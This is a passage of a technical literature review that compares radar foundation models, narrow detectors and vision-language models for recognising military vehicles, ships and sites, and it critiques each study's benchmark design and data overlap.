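Radar pretraining, exposure to images from the test domain and the training objective could each explain why some encoders did better. Comparing ordinary DINOv2 with the base radar-pretrained version best isolates the effect of radar pretraining, because the two share a design and starting weights and the base version had seen no ATRNet-STAR images. Radar pretraining added 32 points with fixed features, but only two to four when the encoder was tuned with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

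Liu and colleagues' results allow a similar check using one of their networks, HiViT, which has the same design as SARATR-X but uses weights pretrained on photographs. HiViT scored 86.8% on SOC-40, against 96.4% for SARATR-X, and 68.0% on SOC-50, against 85.2%. Liu and colleagues froze some early layers of both networks, which probably made the pretraining matter more than it does when every layer can change.

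Exposure to the test domain explains much of the extended encoder's lead. The encoder averaged 76.3% on the seven ATRNet-STAR tasks with nearest neighbour, 22.9 points above the base version, but gained only 6.7 points on the three tasks with MSTAR's vehicles. The smaller gain shows that more radar data helps in general, and SAMPLE alone rose by 13.4 points although none of the added images came from that dataset. The rest of the larger gain probably comes from having seen the same vehicles, sensor and scenes.

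Exposure to test images was greater for the five extended operating conditions. Their splits rearrange the same images that SOC-40 uses, so roughly 70% of the scene test images were already in the extended encoder's pretraining data, without labels. Inkawhich acknowledges this and argues that it is a legitimate setting called transductive learning, in which a model may adapt to the unlabelled images it is about to classify.

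An air force that regularly images one area could do something similar. But each image in the study was already cropped around one of the 40 vehicles, and the number of images per vehicle was balanced. In the field, a detector or an analyst would first have to find the vehicles.

*SARATR-X-v2* (2026) includes 68,091 ATRNet-STAR images and 12,092 MSTAR images in its pretraining data and also tests on both datasets. The ATRNet-STAR count equals the size of the SOC-40 training set, so the SOC-40 test images may have been left out of pretraining, but the model had still seen the same vehicles and scenes.

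In *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed Inkawhich's approach with more than 360,000 radar images and excluded test images and their near-duplicates from pretraining. They also trained the encoder to give each patch similar features with and without artificial speckle. They report the best results on most of their classification and detection measures.

*SAREO-FM* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence. It compares its model, pretrained on radar and optical images, with SARMAE, an earlier radar model, using frozen encoders. SAREO-FM led at every label count on a ship dataset included in its pretraining data, by 5.7 points with five labels per class. On an aircraft dataset outside that data, SARMAE did better with one or two labels per class, and SAREO-FM led by only 1.0 point with five.

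The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate. SARATR-X uses masked modelling, while the base radar encoder uses view matching. The base encoder led by 18 points with nearest neighbour and by 2.2 with LoRA, but SARATR-X led with full fine-tuning. This fits the known weakness of masked models when their features are fixed, but the two models also differ in design, pretraining data and starting weights. The 11-million-parameter network is a better clue, because it also learned by matching views of radar images and came within 1.3 points of the base encoder at an eighth of its size.

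Inkawhich did not train any network from scratch on labelled radar images, so the study can rank pretrained encoders but can't show whether pretraining beats a good narrow model. The nearest substitute for such a model is Liu and colleagues' HDANet. The fully fine-tuned base encoder beat HDANet's published scores on six of the seven splits, by margins from 10 points on SOC-40 to 28 on SOC-50.

Differences in training effort may explain part of that margin. Inkawhich's run of SARATR-X beat Liu and colleagues' figures on every split, by 2.1 to 6.7 points, and HDANet might improve as much if trained the same way. A gain of that size would close much of a 10-point gap but not a 28-point one.

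### Changed backgrounds and viewing angles

The extended encoder with LoRA scored highest at naming vehicles against a new background, with 47.6%. The other results on the same split are much lower.

| Model | Accuracy on new scenes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-trained DINOv2, extended, after seeing unlabelled images of the test scenes | 47.6 | Inkawhich |
| HDANet (narrow) | 33.6 | Liu and colleagues |
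| ConvNeXt, background removed | 30.8 | Shaya |
| Radar-trained DINOv2, base | 27.1 | Inkawhich |
| Ordinary DINOv2 | 24.3 | Inkawhich |
| ConvNeXt, whole chip | 22.8 | Shaya |
| SARATR-X | 16.8, 19.5 and 21.6 | Shaya, Liu and colleagues, Inkawhich |

The narrow model scored highest when models had no exposure to the test scenes. However, gaps of a few points mean little, because the scores come from three studies with different recipes, and only Inkawhich averaged over classes. Changing the recipe alone moved SARATR-X's score by almost five points.

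Shaya tested why the scene matters so much. A ConvNeXt given only the background, with the vehicle blanked out, scored 75.6% on new chips from the training scenes and 6.9% on the new scenes. The background helped identify vehicles only in scenes the network had been trained on. Removing the background from the whole chip raised accuracy on the new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%.

But 30.8% is still low, so the background is only part of the problem. Nearby buildings and trees block some of a vehicle's echo and add echoes of their own. Shaya's square of visible pixels was also 80 pixels wide, and a typical vehicle's box is 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the visible area was still ground.

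Radar pretraining increased the reliance on background. When the vehicle was removed from the images, the radar-pretrained SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on SOC-40, against 73.3% and 63.3% for ConvNeXt. On whole chips, the two models scored within half a point of each other, so the difference would not show up in a standard test. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that filling in hidden patches of radar images teaches an encoder a lot about terrain.

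Viewing angle is the other persistent weakness. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on 230 image chips per vehicle type and tested it at depression angles missing from training. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of chips over more angles did not help.

Accuracy on rare vehicles was lowest when the common ones were well covered in training. In another test, 30 of the 40 types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. With a 45° gap, ConvNeXt identified those ten correctly 9.0% of the time, against 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 well-covered types. The network apparently learned to associate the angle itself with those 30 types. Shaya proposes checking, for each candidate type, how far the image's angle is from the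 nearest training image, and sending the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

### Ships

Liu and colleagues pretrained several networks with labels on ATRNet-STAR, a dataset of radar images of vehicles, then fine-tuned them on other datasets with five labelled examples per class. The pretraining clearly helped on vehicles and aircraft but not on ships at sea.

In *Fusion of Foundation Models for Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) compared six domain foundation models with three networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They froze every encoder and trained a small three-layer classifier on its features. FUSARShip has 3,152 images of nine ship types, and OpenSARShip has 7,537 images of six. Both datasets are very unbalanced. OpenSARShip, for example, has 5,303 cargo ships and 62 tugs. The table therefore gives macro F1 next to accuracy. Macro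 F1 averages the F1 scores for each ship type, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Pretraining | FUSARShip accuracy | FUSARShip macro F1 | OpenSARShip accuracy | OpenSARShip macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 52.6 | 7.7 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| VGG-16 | Photographs | 64.1 | 40.5 | 71.3 | 19.9 |
| ViT | Photographs | 53.3 | 22.5 | 73.7 | 27.0 |
| Prithvi | Optical satellite | 48.0 | 33.2 | 35.0 | 20.1 |
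| ScaleMAE | Optical satellite | 48.0 | 34.4 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| SSL4EO | Satellite | 60.1 | 42.4 | 56.7 | 31.7 |
| DOFA | Radar and optical | 63.2 | 37.0 | 59.9 | 32.1 |
| SAR-JEPA | Radar | 60.7 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 27.0 |
| SARDet-100K | Radar, with labels | 63.2 | 47.7 | 68.9 | 33.4 |

The best ImageNet network was more accurate than all six foundation models on both datasets. That lead means little on OpenSARShip, where answering "cargo" every time would score about 70%. Prithvi, ScaleMAE and DOFA had lower macro F1 scores than VGG-16 on FUSARShip, and Prithvi and ScaleMAE had lower scores than the ViT on OpenSARShip. Prithvi may have done poorly because it expects six spectral bands and received three copies of one radar channel.

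SARDet-100K had the best macro F1 on both. It uses the same ResNet-50 design as the weakest ImageNet network, but it was pretrained on labelled object detection in radar images, a task close to the one being tested. It still scored poorly on rare types, with an F1 of 17.1 for tugs on OpenSARShip. That number is very uncertain because the test set held only about six tugs.

The training data for the small classifier can matter as much as the encoder. Awais, Reggiannini and Moroni (2026), in *Enhancing Foundation Models for Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification via Targeted Oversampling*, created extra training examples of rare ships by interpolating between the features of real ones. On OpenSARShip, this raised DOFA's macro F1 from 34.4 to 38.6 and SAR-JEPA's from 25.9 to 32.3. They did not try the method on the ImageNet networks, which accounts for part of the foundation models' larger lead.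 Neither ship study fine-tuned an encoder or trained a network from scratch.

SARDet-100K's lead also disappeared when the test images came from a different satellite than the training images. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) used only cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats, the classes shared by the FUSARShip and OpenSARShip datasets. FUSARShip's images have a resolution of about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip's about 20 metres. When trained and tested on FUSARShip, SARDet-100K averaged 73.4% accuracy across the three classes. When trained on OpenSARShip and tested on FUSARShip, it averaged 32.0%, and all six models scored between 30.5% and 33.3%, no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Prithvi still classified 64.5% of all the ships correctly because it recognised nearly every cargo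 ship, but it recognised no tankers or fishing boats.

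## Radar detection and mapping with encoders from general multimodal models

Radar users need to find targets in large scenes and label every pixel of a map, as well as identify vehicles in cropped images. Developers have mostly pursued detection and mapping by pretraining on ever larger collections of radar images. In *SARVIA*, Li, Tian and Sun (2026) question whether this is still necessary, because general models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 already contain strong encoders.

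Qwen3.5 is a vision-language model that answers in sentences. A small network called the merger passes features from its encoder to its language model. Li and colleagues used only the encoder, in place of one pretrained on radar.

### The encoder before and after radar adaptation

They compared encoders on a seven-class land-cover task, which they built from images by the radar satellite company Umbra. They gave each encoder the same mapping layers, fine-tuned it on 274 labelled chips of 512 × 512 pixels, and scored it on 654 others. The scores are mIoU out of 100. The last column gives the estimated computing time for the radar or satellite training alone.

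| Encoder | As released | After radar adaptation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraMind (satellite) | 34.7 | – | about 5,122 |
| SARMAE (radar) | 33.1 | – | about 320 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28.4 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 33.8 | 35.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.3 | 35.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 36.3 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.9 | 40.0 | 2.6 |

The Qwen3.5-2B encoder beat both domain foundation models before any radar adaptation, and about two GPU-hours of adaptation added another 3.4 points. The two GPU-hours don't include Qwen's general training, which Alibaba had already done.

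Being a general model was not enough for an encoder to do well. The encoder from Qwen3-VL-2B, an older general model, scored only 28.4, and even after adaptation it stayed below TerraMind and SARMAE. The gap between the two Qwen generations was more than twice the gain from adapting the newer one. Li and colleagues did not isolate which change between the generations caused the gap.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found in *SARMAE* that a strong general encoder can do badly on radar. On another radar mapping task, DINOv3 reached an mIoU of 58.4 after fine-tuning, below the 60.3 of a masked autoencoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. Continuing the autoencoder's pretraining on more than a million radar images raised its mIoU to 64.4.

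SARMAE itself relies a good deal on general models. Liu and colleagues started from weights pretrained on photographs. Where they had an optical image of the same place, they trained the radar encoder to match the features that a frozen DINOv3 produced for that image. This guidance raised the score on a ship-detection dataset from 64.4 to 68.1, while radar pretraining without it had gained only 0.4 points.

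Two choices in the Umbra test probably favoured the Qwen encoders. Li and colleagues used the 654 evaluation chips to choose the length of adaptation and other settings, so the 39.7 is somewhat optimistic. They also fine-tuned the encoders at a learning rate 200 times lower than the mapping layers, so the encoders can't have changed much, and masked models such as SARMAE tend to do worst when their weights stay nearly fixed. Neither choice explains why the unadapted Qwen3.5 encoder did so much better than its predecessor, which went through the same test.

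### Questions with computable answers

The adaptation uses no human labels. Li and colleagues collected about 859,000 unlabelled records from three public datasets, including pairs of radar and optical images of the same place, and wrote software that generates questions from them. The software can compute every answer because it either altered the image or has the original radar measurements.

One example asks which quadrant of a radar image has the largest share of its power in its brightest 1% of pixels. For each quadrant, the software calculates

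$$C = \frac{\text{power in the brightest 1\% of pixels}}{\text{power in all pixels}}$$

and the answer is the quadrant with the highest $C$, such as "BR" for bottom right. A quadrant with a few metal structures should score high because a handful of pixels return much of the energy, while a bare field spreads it more evenly. The software discards the question if the winner leads the runner-up by 5% or less, or if the displayed image and the original measurements give different answers.

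In other questions, the model must put shuffled patches back in order, find a flipped patch, or pick the optical image that shows the same place as a radar crop. Of the 87 variants in total, 24 would work on any kind of image and 63 are specific to radar.

Training then works as it does for any language model. The model receives the images and the question, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, summed over its tokens. Li and colleagues added LoRA corrections to the encoder, the merger and the language model. They trained for 600 updates of 128 questions each, or 76,800 in all.

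They also changed the mix of questions during training. The main term in a task's priority is $4r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of its starting loss that remains. It equals 1 when half the loss remains and 0.36 when either 90% or 10% does, so tasks the model has mastered or can't learn get fewer questions. Other terms favour tasks whose loss is falling quickly or has started to rise again.

Training on radar questions alone raised the Qwen3.5-2B encoder's score from 36.3 to 37.9, and training on general image questions alone raised it to 37.3. Using both raised it to 38.2, and changing the mix of the two raised it to 39.7.

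After training, Li and colleagues merged the corrections into the encoder and discarded the language model and the merger. The exported encoder can't answer questions, and like any other backbone, it needs a new detection or mapping head and fine-tuning on labelled images. Better answers did not guarantee a better encoder. Between 600 and 800 updates, the model's answers became more accurate while the mapping score fell from 39.7 to 38.6.

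### Six benchmarks and the small detectors

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the adapted Qwen3.5-2B encoder on six public datasets. The table reports mIoU for mapping and average precision for detection, either at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (AP50) or averaged over 0.5 and stricter thresholds (mAP). It also gives the best task-specific model that Li and colleagues listed.

| Benchmark | Task-specific model | TerraMind | SARMAE | Adapted Qwen encoder |
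|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSAR, tilted boxes (AP50) | 68.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| SARDet-100K, upright boxes (mAP) | – | 50.6 | 54.1 | 59.2 |
| M4-SAR, bridges, airports and other infrastructure (AP50) | – | 40.3 | 43.4 | 50.9 |
| OpenEarthMap-SAR, land cover | 35.1 | 33.5 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| AIR-PolSAR-Seg-2.0, terrain | 92.1 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 94.6 |
| WHU-OPT-SAR, land cover | 47.1 | 48.7 | 47.8 | 48.8 |

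The adapted encoder came first on all six, but its lead over TerraMind on WHU-OPT-SAR was under 0.1 points, effectively a tie. A narrow model beat both TerraMind and SARMAE on two of the mapping tasks. On one of them, OpenEarthMap-SAR, the narrow model was a U-Net, which finished 1.8 points behind the adapted encoder. That dataset is not fully independent of the tuning, because the Umbra chips share its regions and labels.

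RSAR gives the clearest comparison with small detectors. Three detectors built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, scored between 64.8 and 68.0. The lowest-scoring one, Oriented R-CNN, uses the same detector design that Li and colleagues attached to the Qwen encoder, so the 8.6-point difference between the two comes from the backbone and its training. The Qwen encoder is roughly ten times larger than ResNet-50. Small detectors like these usually start from weights pretrained on photographs, so they are narrow in purpose but not trained from scratch.

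OlmoEarth, a foundation model trained on a broad range of satellite data, including radar images, also did poorly on RSAR. It scored 57.9, well below the ResNet-50 detectors. The gap may be partly due to a fine-tuning recipe that didn't suit the model, since changing the recipe has reversed the ranking of satellite models in other benchmarks.

Some of Li and colleagues' baselines are weaker than they should be. They list 54.1 for SARMAE on SARDet-100K, but Liu and colleagues reported 63.1, which would put SARMAE ahead of the adapted Qwen encoder. SARATR-X also scored lower in Li and colleagues' table, but by only three points, so a harder test set is unlikely to explain all of SARMAE's nine-point difference.

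In the SARMAE paper, Liu and colleagues listed the ResNet-50 detector RoI Transformer at 35.0 on RSAR in a column of AP50 scores, but that figure appears to be its mAP. Its AP50 is about 67.0, slightly above the smaller SARMAE model's 66.8.

### A radar-only model that beats the small detectors

In *Pretraining Linear-Time Foundation Models on Information-Thin SAR Images*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained an encoder, SARVim, from random weights on 1.07 million radar images from 29 public datasets, without using any photographs.

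Their design starts from speckle. *SARATR-X-v2* sets out why speckle makes raw pixels a poor training target. The measured brightness of a pixel is $x = s \cdot n$, where $s$ is the true echo strength and $n$ is random speckle with a mean of 1 and a variance of $1/L$. $L$ is the number of independent looks averaged to make the image. Even a network that predicts $s$ perfectly has an expected squared error of

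$$E\left[(s - s n)^2\right] = \frac{s^2}{L}.$$

In a single-look image, the typical error is as large as the signal. Much of what a model trains on is noise that would differ if the radar imaged the same scene again.

Wang and colleagues trained SARVim to reconstruct more stable quantities, such as the ratio between the average brightness on two sides of a point. Averaging reduces speckle, and the ratio stays the same if the whole image becomes brighter. They also hid patches with strong, concentrated echoes more often than background patches, because objects of interest cover little of a radar image. Labelled boxes covered a median of 1.7% of the image in four radar detection datasets, against 38.6% in COCO, a standard set of photographs.

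SARVim also processes an image's patches in sequence and updates a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer compares every patch with every other. SARVim's computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of patches. It was slower than comparable transformers on images 640 pixels wide but four to five times faster on images 2,048 pixels wide, which matters for searching large scenes.

Li et al. and Wang et al. tested on four of the same benchmarks. The table compares their best scores with SARATR-X-v2's scores, taken from Wang et al., and the best task-specific result in either paper.

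| Benchmark | Task-specific model | Adapted Qwen encoder | SARVim | SARATR-X-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSAR (AP50) | 73.1 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 77.3 |
| SARDet-100K (mAP) | 56.4 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 68.7 |
| AIR-PolSAR-Seg-2.0 (mIoU) | 92.1 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| WHU-OPT-SAR (mIoU) | 47.1 | 48.8 | 47.8 | 47.1 |

In these figures, both radar-pretrained models score well above the adapted Qwen encoder on the detection benchmarks RSAR and SARDet-100K. Li and colleagues left SARATR-X-v2 out of their tables for those two benchmarks. The narrow models also look stronger, as O2-RTDETR, a detector with a smaller backbone than ResNet-50, reaches 73.1 on RSAR, only slightly below the Qwen encoder. The general encoder still does well on mapping, with the highest score on one benchmark and the second highest on the other.

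The scores come from different training set-ups, and Wang and colleagues copied their competitors' results from earlier papers. Li and colleagues report a score of 90.2 for the larger SARATR-X-v2 on AIR-PolSAR-Seg-2.0, while Wang and colleagues report 95.3 for the same model. The papers therefore don't support a firm ranking of the general and radar-only approaches, but they contradict the claim that a briefly adapted general encoder has overtaken radar pretraining everywhere.

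SARVim's lead over narrow models is also largest where its pretraining data was closest to the test data. Wang and colleagues removed test images from the pretraining data, but the data included all 78,837 RSAR training images, without their labels. On RSAR, SARVim beat the best task-specific detector by 9.5 points. On WHU-OPT-SAR, which was not in the pretraining data, its lead was only 0.7 points. RSAR tests detection and WHU-OPT-SAR tests mapping, so the overlap may not fully explain the difference.

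SARVim's gain over small detectors in finding targets is modest. On the ship dataset SSDD, its mAP was 74.2 and the best task-specific detector's was 64.9, but at the looser AP50 threshold the scores were 98.7 and 97.9. On the vehicle dataset SIVED, a ResNet-50 detector had a higher AP50 than SARVim, 99.1 against 98.0. SARVim mostly draws tighter boxes around targets that a small detector also finds. Tighter boxes help in measuring a ship's length but matter less for detecting its presence.

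When Wang and colleagues multiplied the SSDD test images by extra speckle equivalent to four looks, SARVim's mAP fell from 74.1 to 53.6. With single-look speckle, it fell to 18.3. They did not run the small detectors on the noisier images, so the test doesn't show whether radar pretraining makes a model more or less sensitive to noise.

### Whether scarce data holds radar models back

Chen and colleagues rated 115 foundation models relevant to radar (75 vision models and 40 vision-language models) from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including performance on radar tasks. They did not run the models on a common test. A language model (GPT-5.6-Sol) suggested most of the scores based on each model's own paper, and human reviewers made the final decisions. The performance score also depends on how many tasks the paper covered, how strong its baselines were and whether others could reproduce its results,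 so it partly rates the paper itself.

Vision-language models trained only on radar showed no clear advantage over those trained on radar together with other sensors. The eight radar-only models had an average performance level of 3.75, and the ten mixed ones averaged 3.7. The 22 models trained without radar averaged 2.7, so some exposure to radar seems to matter.

Chen and colleagues attribute the missing advantage largely to data scarcity. Governments and companies restrict the release of radar images, and labelling them takes experts, so radar-only models are smaller and learn from fewer examples. This explanation is plausible, but the ratings don't test it. It could be tested directly by training the same model on increasing amounts of radar data and checking whether an advantage appeared.

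The published levels only partly support the explanation. For training data, the radar-only models average 4.25 and the mixed ones 4.3, but that level combines the amount of data with its variety and public availability. Chen and colleagues report that the radar-only models score markedly lower on the amount of data alone and on model size.

Among vision models without language, the radar-only ones rated highest on radar tasks despite the same shortage of images. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models bring knowledge from text that makes up for training on less radar data. SARATR-X-v2 was the only vision model to reach the top performance level, and six of the rating's authors had helped develop it.

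SARVim's results also suggest that the amount of data is only part of the problem for encoders. With the same million training images, Wang and colleagues' encoder scored 47.7 on WHU-OPT-SAR when they favoured strong echoes in choosing which patches to hide, but 44.2 when they hid patches at random. The best task-specific model scored 47.1. Data scarcity therefore explains the problem better for models that need radar images paired with text than for encoders that learn from images alone.

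### Labels behind the scores

Both the general and the radar-only encoders needed many labels to reach most of these scores. The six benchmarks that Li and colleagues used each have between 1,233 and 94,493 labelled training images. Their Umbra set has only 274, but at 512 × 512 pixels each, these images total 72 million pixels, and the classes are common types of land cover. Neither the benchmark results nor the Umbra results show how well the encoders would perform on a vehicle that appears in only a handful of images.

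One of Wang and colleagues' tests comes closer to measuring whether an encoder can recognise a rare target from a few radar examples. With five labelled images for each of MSTAR's ten vehicles, a linear probe on SARVim's fixed features reached 96.9% accuracy, against 90.3% for the best task-specific method. But SARVim's pretraining data included other MSTAR images, so the encoder had already been trained on unlabelled images of the same vehicles. Li and colleagues ran no comparable test on the Qwen encoder, so its ability to recognise rare targets this way remains unmeasured.

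## Vision-language models asked to name military vehicles

A vision-language model might recognise a rare vehicle without any labelled images of it. The user types a name or description, or supplies a few pictures, and the model's weights don't change. A narrow model needs new labelled images and more training for each vehicle added.

CLIP turns its similarity score $s_k$ between the image and each candidate name $k$ into a probability:

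$$p(k) = \frac{e^{s_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/t}}$$

The constant $t$ controls how sharply the model favours the best match. Adding a vehicle only adds one term to the sum. But the probabilities over the listed names always total 1, so a vehicle missing from the list still gets one of those names. Models that answer in sentences can produce any name, including one that belongs to no vehicle.

### Current models on radar and satellite images

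The best current models can often name an object in a radar image but can rarely find it. *XLSAR-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 405 radar scenes that average 7,153 pixels on each side. In the naming task, the model picks the class of an indicated object from a list. In the locating task, the model gets a description of an object and must return a box that overlaps the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The models were not trained on the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of English questions each model answered correctly.

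| Model | Naming | Counting | Locating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash (general) | 84.8 | 51.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-6.1-sol (general) | 80.8 | 48.2 | 10.2 |
| SARChat (trained on radar) | 80.2 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 57.4 | 41.9 | 0.0 |

SARChat uses a language model with about 4 billion parameters and scored within a point of GPT-6.1-sol at naming objects. Radar training can apparently make up for much of a small model's disadvantage in size. The scores are little evidence of how well either model names military vehicles, though, because the datasets that supplied the labelled objects mostly cover ships and bridges, which are much easier to tell apart than T-62 and T-72 tanks.

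Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the general model Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA, which raised its average on the multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 74.7% but did not help it locate objects. Its boxes were almost entirely wrong both before and after, with a mean IoU of about 0.1 out of 100. Much of this is probably because they shrank each scene to fit the model's input. Shrinking a scene from 7,000 pixels wide to 1,000 reduces a 70-pixel ship to ten pixels. *FUSAR-GPT* (2026) describes another difficulty with radar images. Calm water and similar surfaces fill large dark areas, so the model responds mostly to a few bright pixels.

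Results on optical satellite images of military sites are similar. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models on 10,738 images from 24 countries, covering sites such as airports, launch sites and radar stations. The table shows four of the models. For "type of site", the models had to identify a specific kind, such as one model of radar station. "Absent facilities" mixes ordinary questions with misleading ones about things that aren't in the image.

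| Model | Average, all tasks | Type of site | Object present or not | Locating | Absent facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.4 | 87.9 | 85.9 | 0.0 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69.6 | 64.5 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0 | 41.2 | 85.7 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.6 | 69.5 | 74.8 | 25.8 | 87.4 |

Gemini, the strongest model, scored exactly zero, which suggests that it gave its coordinates in a format the scoring didn't expect. GPT-5.4's lead at locating targets is also uncertain, because Lai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write the target descriptions. Human annotators then checked the boxes.

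Qwen rarely answered wrongly when misleading questions referred to absent facilities, but it did poorly when asked whether an object was present. It may tend to answer "no", which avoids false alarms but misses targets. The multiple-choice questions were easier than real identification work in one respect, because Lai and colleagues removed the wrong options that looked most like the right answer.

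### Naming vehicles in photographs

These models do better on ordinary photographs. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested nine versions of CLIP on 18 types of vehicle, including the Leopard 2 tank and the BTR-80 personnel carrier. Zero-shot accuracy ranged from 31.0% to 88.5%, while guessing would score 5.6%. The largest model, PE-Core-G, scored highest, with 1.88 billion parameters in its image encoder. Size was not the only factor, since a newer version with 320 million parameters scored 81.0% and an older one with 304 million scored 55.6%.

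Training a linear probe on that older encoder, with 16 labelled photographs per vehicle type, raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 88.0%. This nearly matched the zero-shot score of a model six times its size, so 288 labelled photographs improved accuracy about as much as switching to a much larger encoder with better pretraining.

Artificial snow changed that comparison. van Woerden and colleagues covered between 0% and 100% of each image with small grey dots and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept on average. The last column shows each model's average accuracy over all levels of snow, calculated by multiplying this share by its accuracy on clear images.

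| Model | Clear images | Share kept in snow | Average accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older encoder, zero-shot | 55.6 | 54.0 | 30.0 |
| Older encoder, probe on 288 photographs | 88.0 | 36.0 | 31.7 |
| Newer encoder of similar size, zero-shot | 81.0 | 60.4 | 48.9 |
| PE-Core-G, zero-shot | 88.5 | 71.4 | 63.2 |

van Woerden and colleagues conclude that the probe made the model less robust. In absolute terms it did no harm, but the labelled photographs added 32 points on clear images and almost nothing in snow. Retraining the whole encoder kept more of the accuracy (44.5%) than the probe did, though still less than the zero-shot model.

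The photographs came from public sources, so CLIP's training data may include some of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder test on footage from the war in Ukraine. It cropped 289 vehicles from three public videos and used a version of CLIP to classify them by function, such as truck or self-propelled artillery. Accuracy was 81% on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. The paper attributes the differences to video quality. Testing only the first two videos would have given no reason to expect the third result.

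All of these tests use images already centred on one vehicle. Finding the vehicle is a separate job, and general detectors do it poorly on military footage. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 80 private videos from France and Norway, which no public model could have trained on. One of them, YOLO-World, is open-vocabulary, meaning it searches for whatever the user names. The detectors only had to mark people and vehicles, not identify their types, but the best family reached an average precision of only about 30%.

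Fine-tuning on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved the results on aerial video but worsened them on video from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their scores make that plausible, but they did not train a detector on such images, so the size of the gain is unknown.

### Draper's system for targets described in words

*An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete recognition system that Draper, a non-profit laboratory in the United States, built around the open-vocabulary detector MM-OVOD. A user defines each target with a few sentences, a few pictures or both. MM-OVOD then proposes boxes and compares each one with those definitions. Draper used this public model without retraining it, and a newer model can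 replace it without changes to the rest of the system.

The system also combines evidence from successive video frames. The usual way to link boxes that show the same object is to multiply their IoU by the similarity of their class scores. Draper's drone moved so far between frames that the boxes often didn't overlap at all, which made the IoU zero. The team therefore used the distance $d$ between the centres of the boxes:

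$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ list the class scores of the two boxes, and a high $q$ means the boxes probably show the same object. The system links matching boxes into a chain and averages their class scores, so one blurred frame has less influence on the final label. It can also stitch the frames into a single image of the ground, with a heat map of where detections accumulate over several passes.

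Palladino and colleagues tested the system on unexploded munitions, not vehicles. A drone flew 8 to 10 metres above a runway set up in 21 layouts, with 410 objects of six types. The weighted average F1 was 0.69. Linking bounding boxes across frames improved detection slightly, but bridging gaps of a frame or more didn't help.

The results depended on how well a verbal description could distinguish a target. A small bomblet that looks like a baseball reached an F1 of 0.92. The 155 mm artillery shell reached 0.43, because the system correctly labelled only 28% of the shells. Its description, bullet-shaped and olive to brown, also fits other munitions on the runway, so the system often mistook the shells for another type. Many armoured vehicles are similarly hard to distinguish with a one-sentence description.

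The evidence on vehicles is a single photograph of a convoy, in which the system picked out the two medical trucks among ordinary ones. Palladino and colleagues suggest their approach may outperform traditional detectors on rare targets, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not run a traditional detector on the runway images.

### Distance, thermal images and prompts

In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) used YOLO-World to draw boxes around objects matching the word "vehicle", then a vision-language model to name what was in each box. They compared 13 models on images of eight military vehicle classes, taken from 1 to 5 kilometres away. Their thermal images came from a driver-assistance dataset of road scenes, so the study has no separate infrared score for military vehicles.

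The prompts either left the answer open or supplied a list of names plus the option "novel". Each kind had a second version that asked the model to describe the vehicle's features before naming it. The table gives accuracy for the prompts that supplied a list and asked for a description.

| Model | 1 km | 2 km | 3–5 km | Thermal road scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 73.5 | 36.4 | 63.1 |
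| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 70.4 | 32.8 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5 | 66.1 | 30.7 | 62.9 |
| CogVLM (open weights) | 68.1 | 58.0 | 20.7 | 58.1 |
| CLIP | 18.4 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 10.3 |

Accuracy held up fairly well to 2 kilometres and then roughly halved for the three largest models. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better at every distance, but they can't recover detail that is missing from a distant image.

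Asking a model to describe a vehicle before naming it helps only if the model describes the features correctly. Asking for the description first raised the large models' scores by several points, with GPT-4o going from 69.3% to 73.6% at 1 kilometre. It lowered the scores of some smaller models, such as LLaVA-NeXT, which fell from 60.8% to 53.8%.

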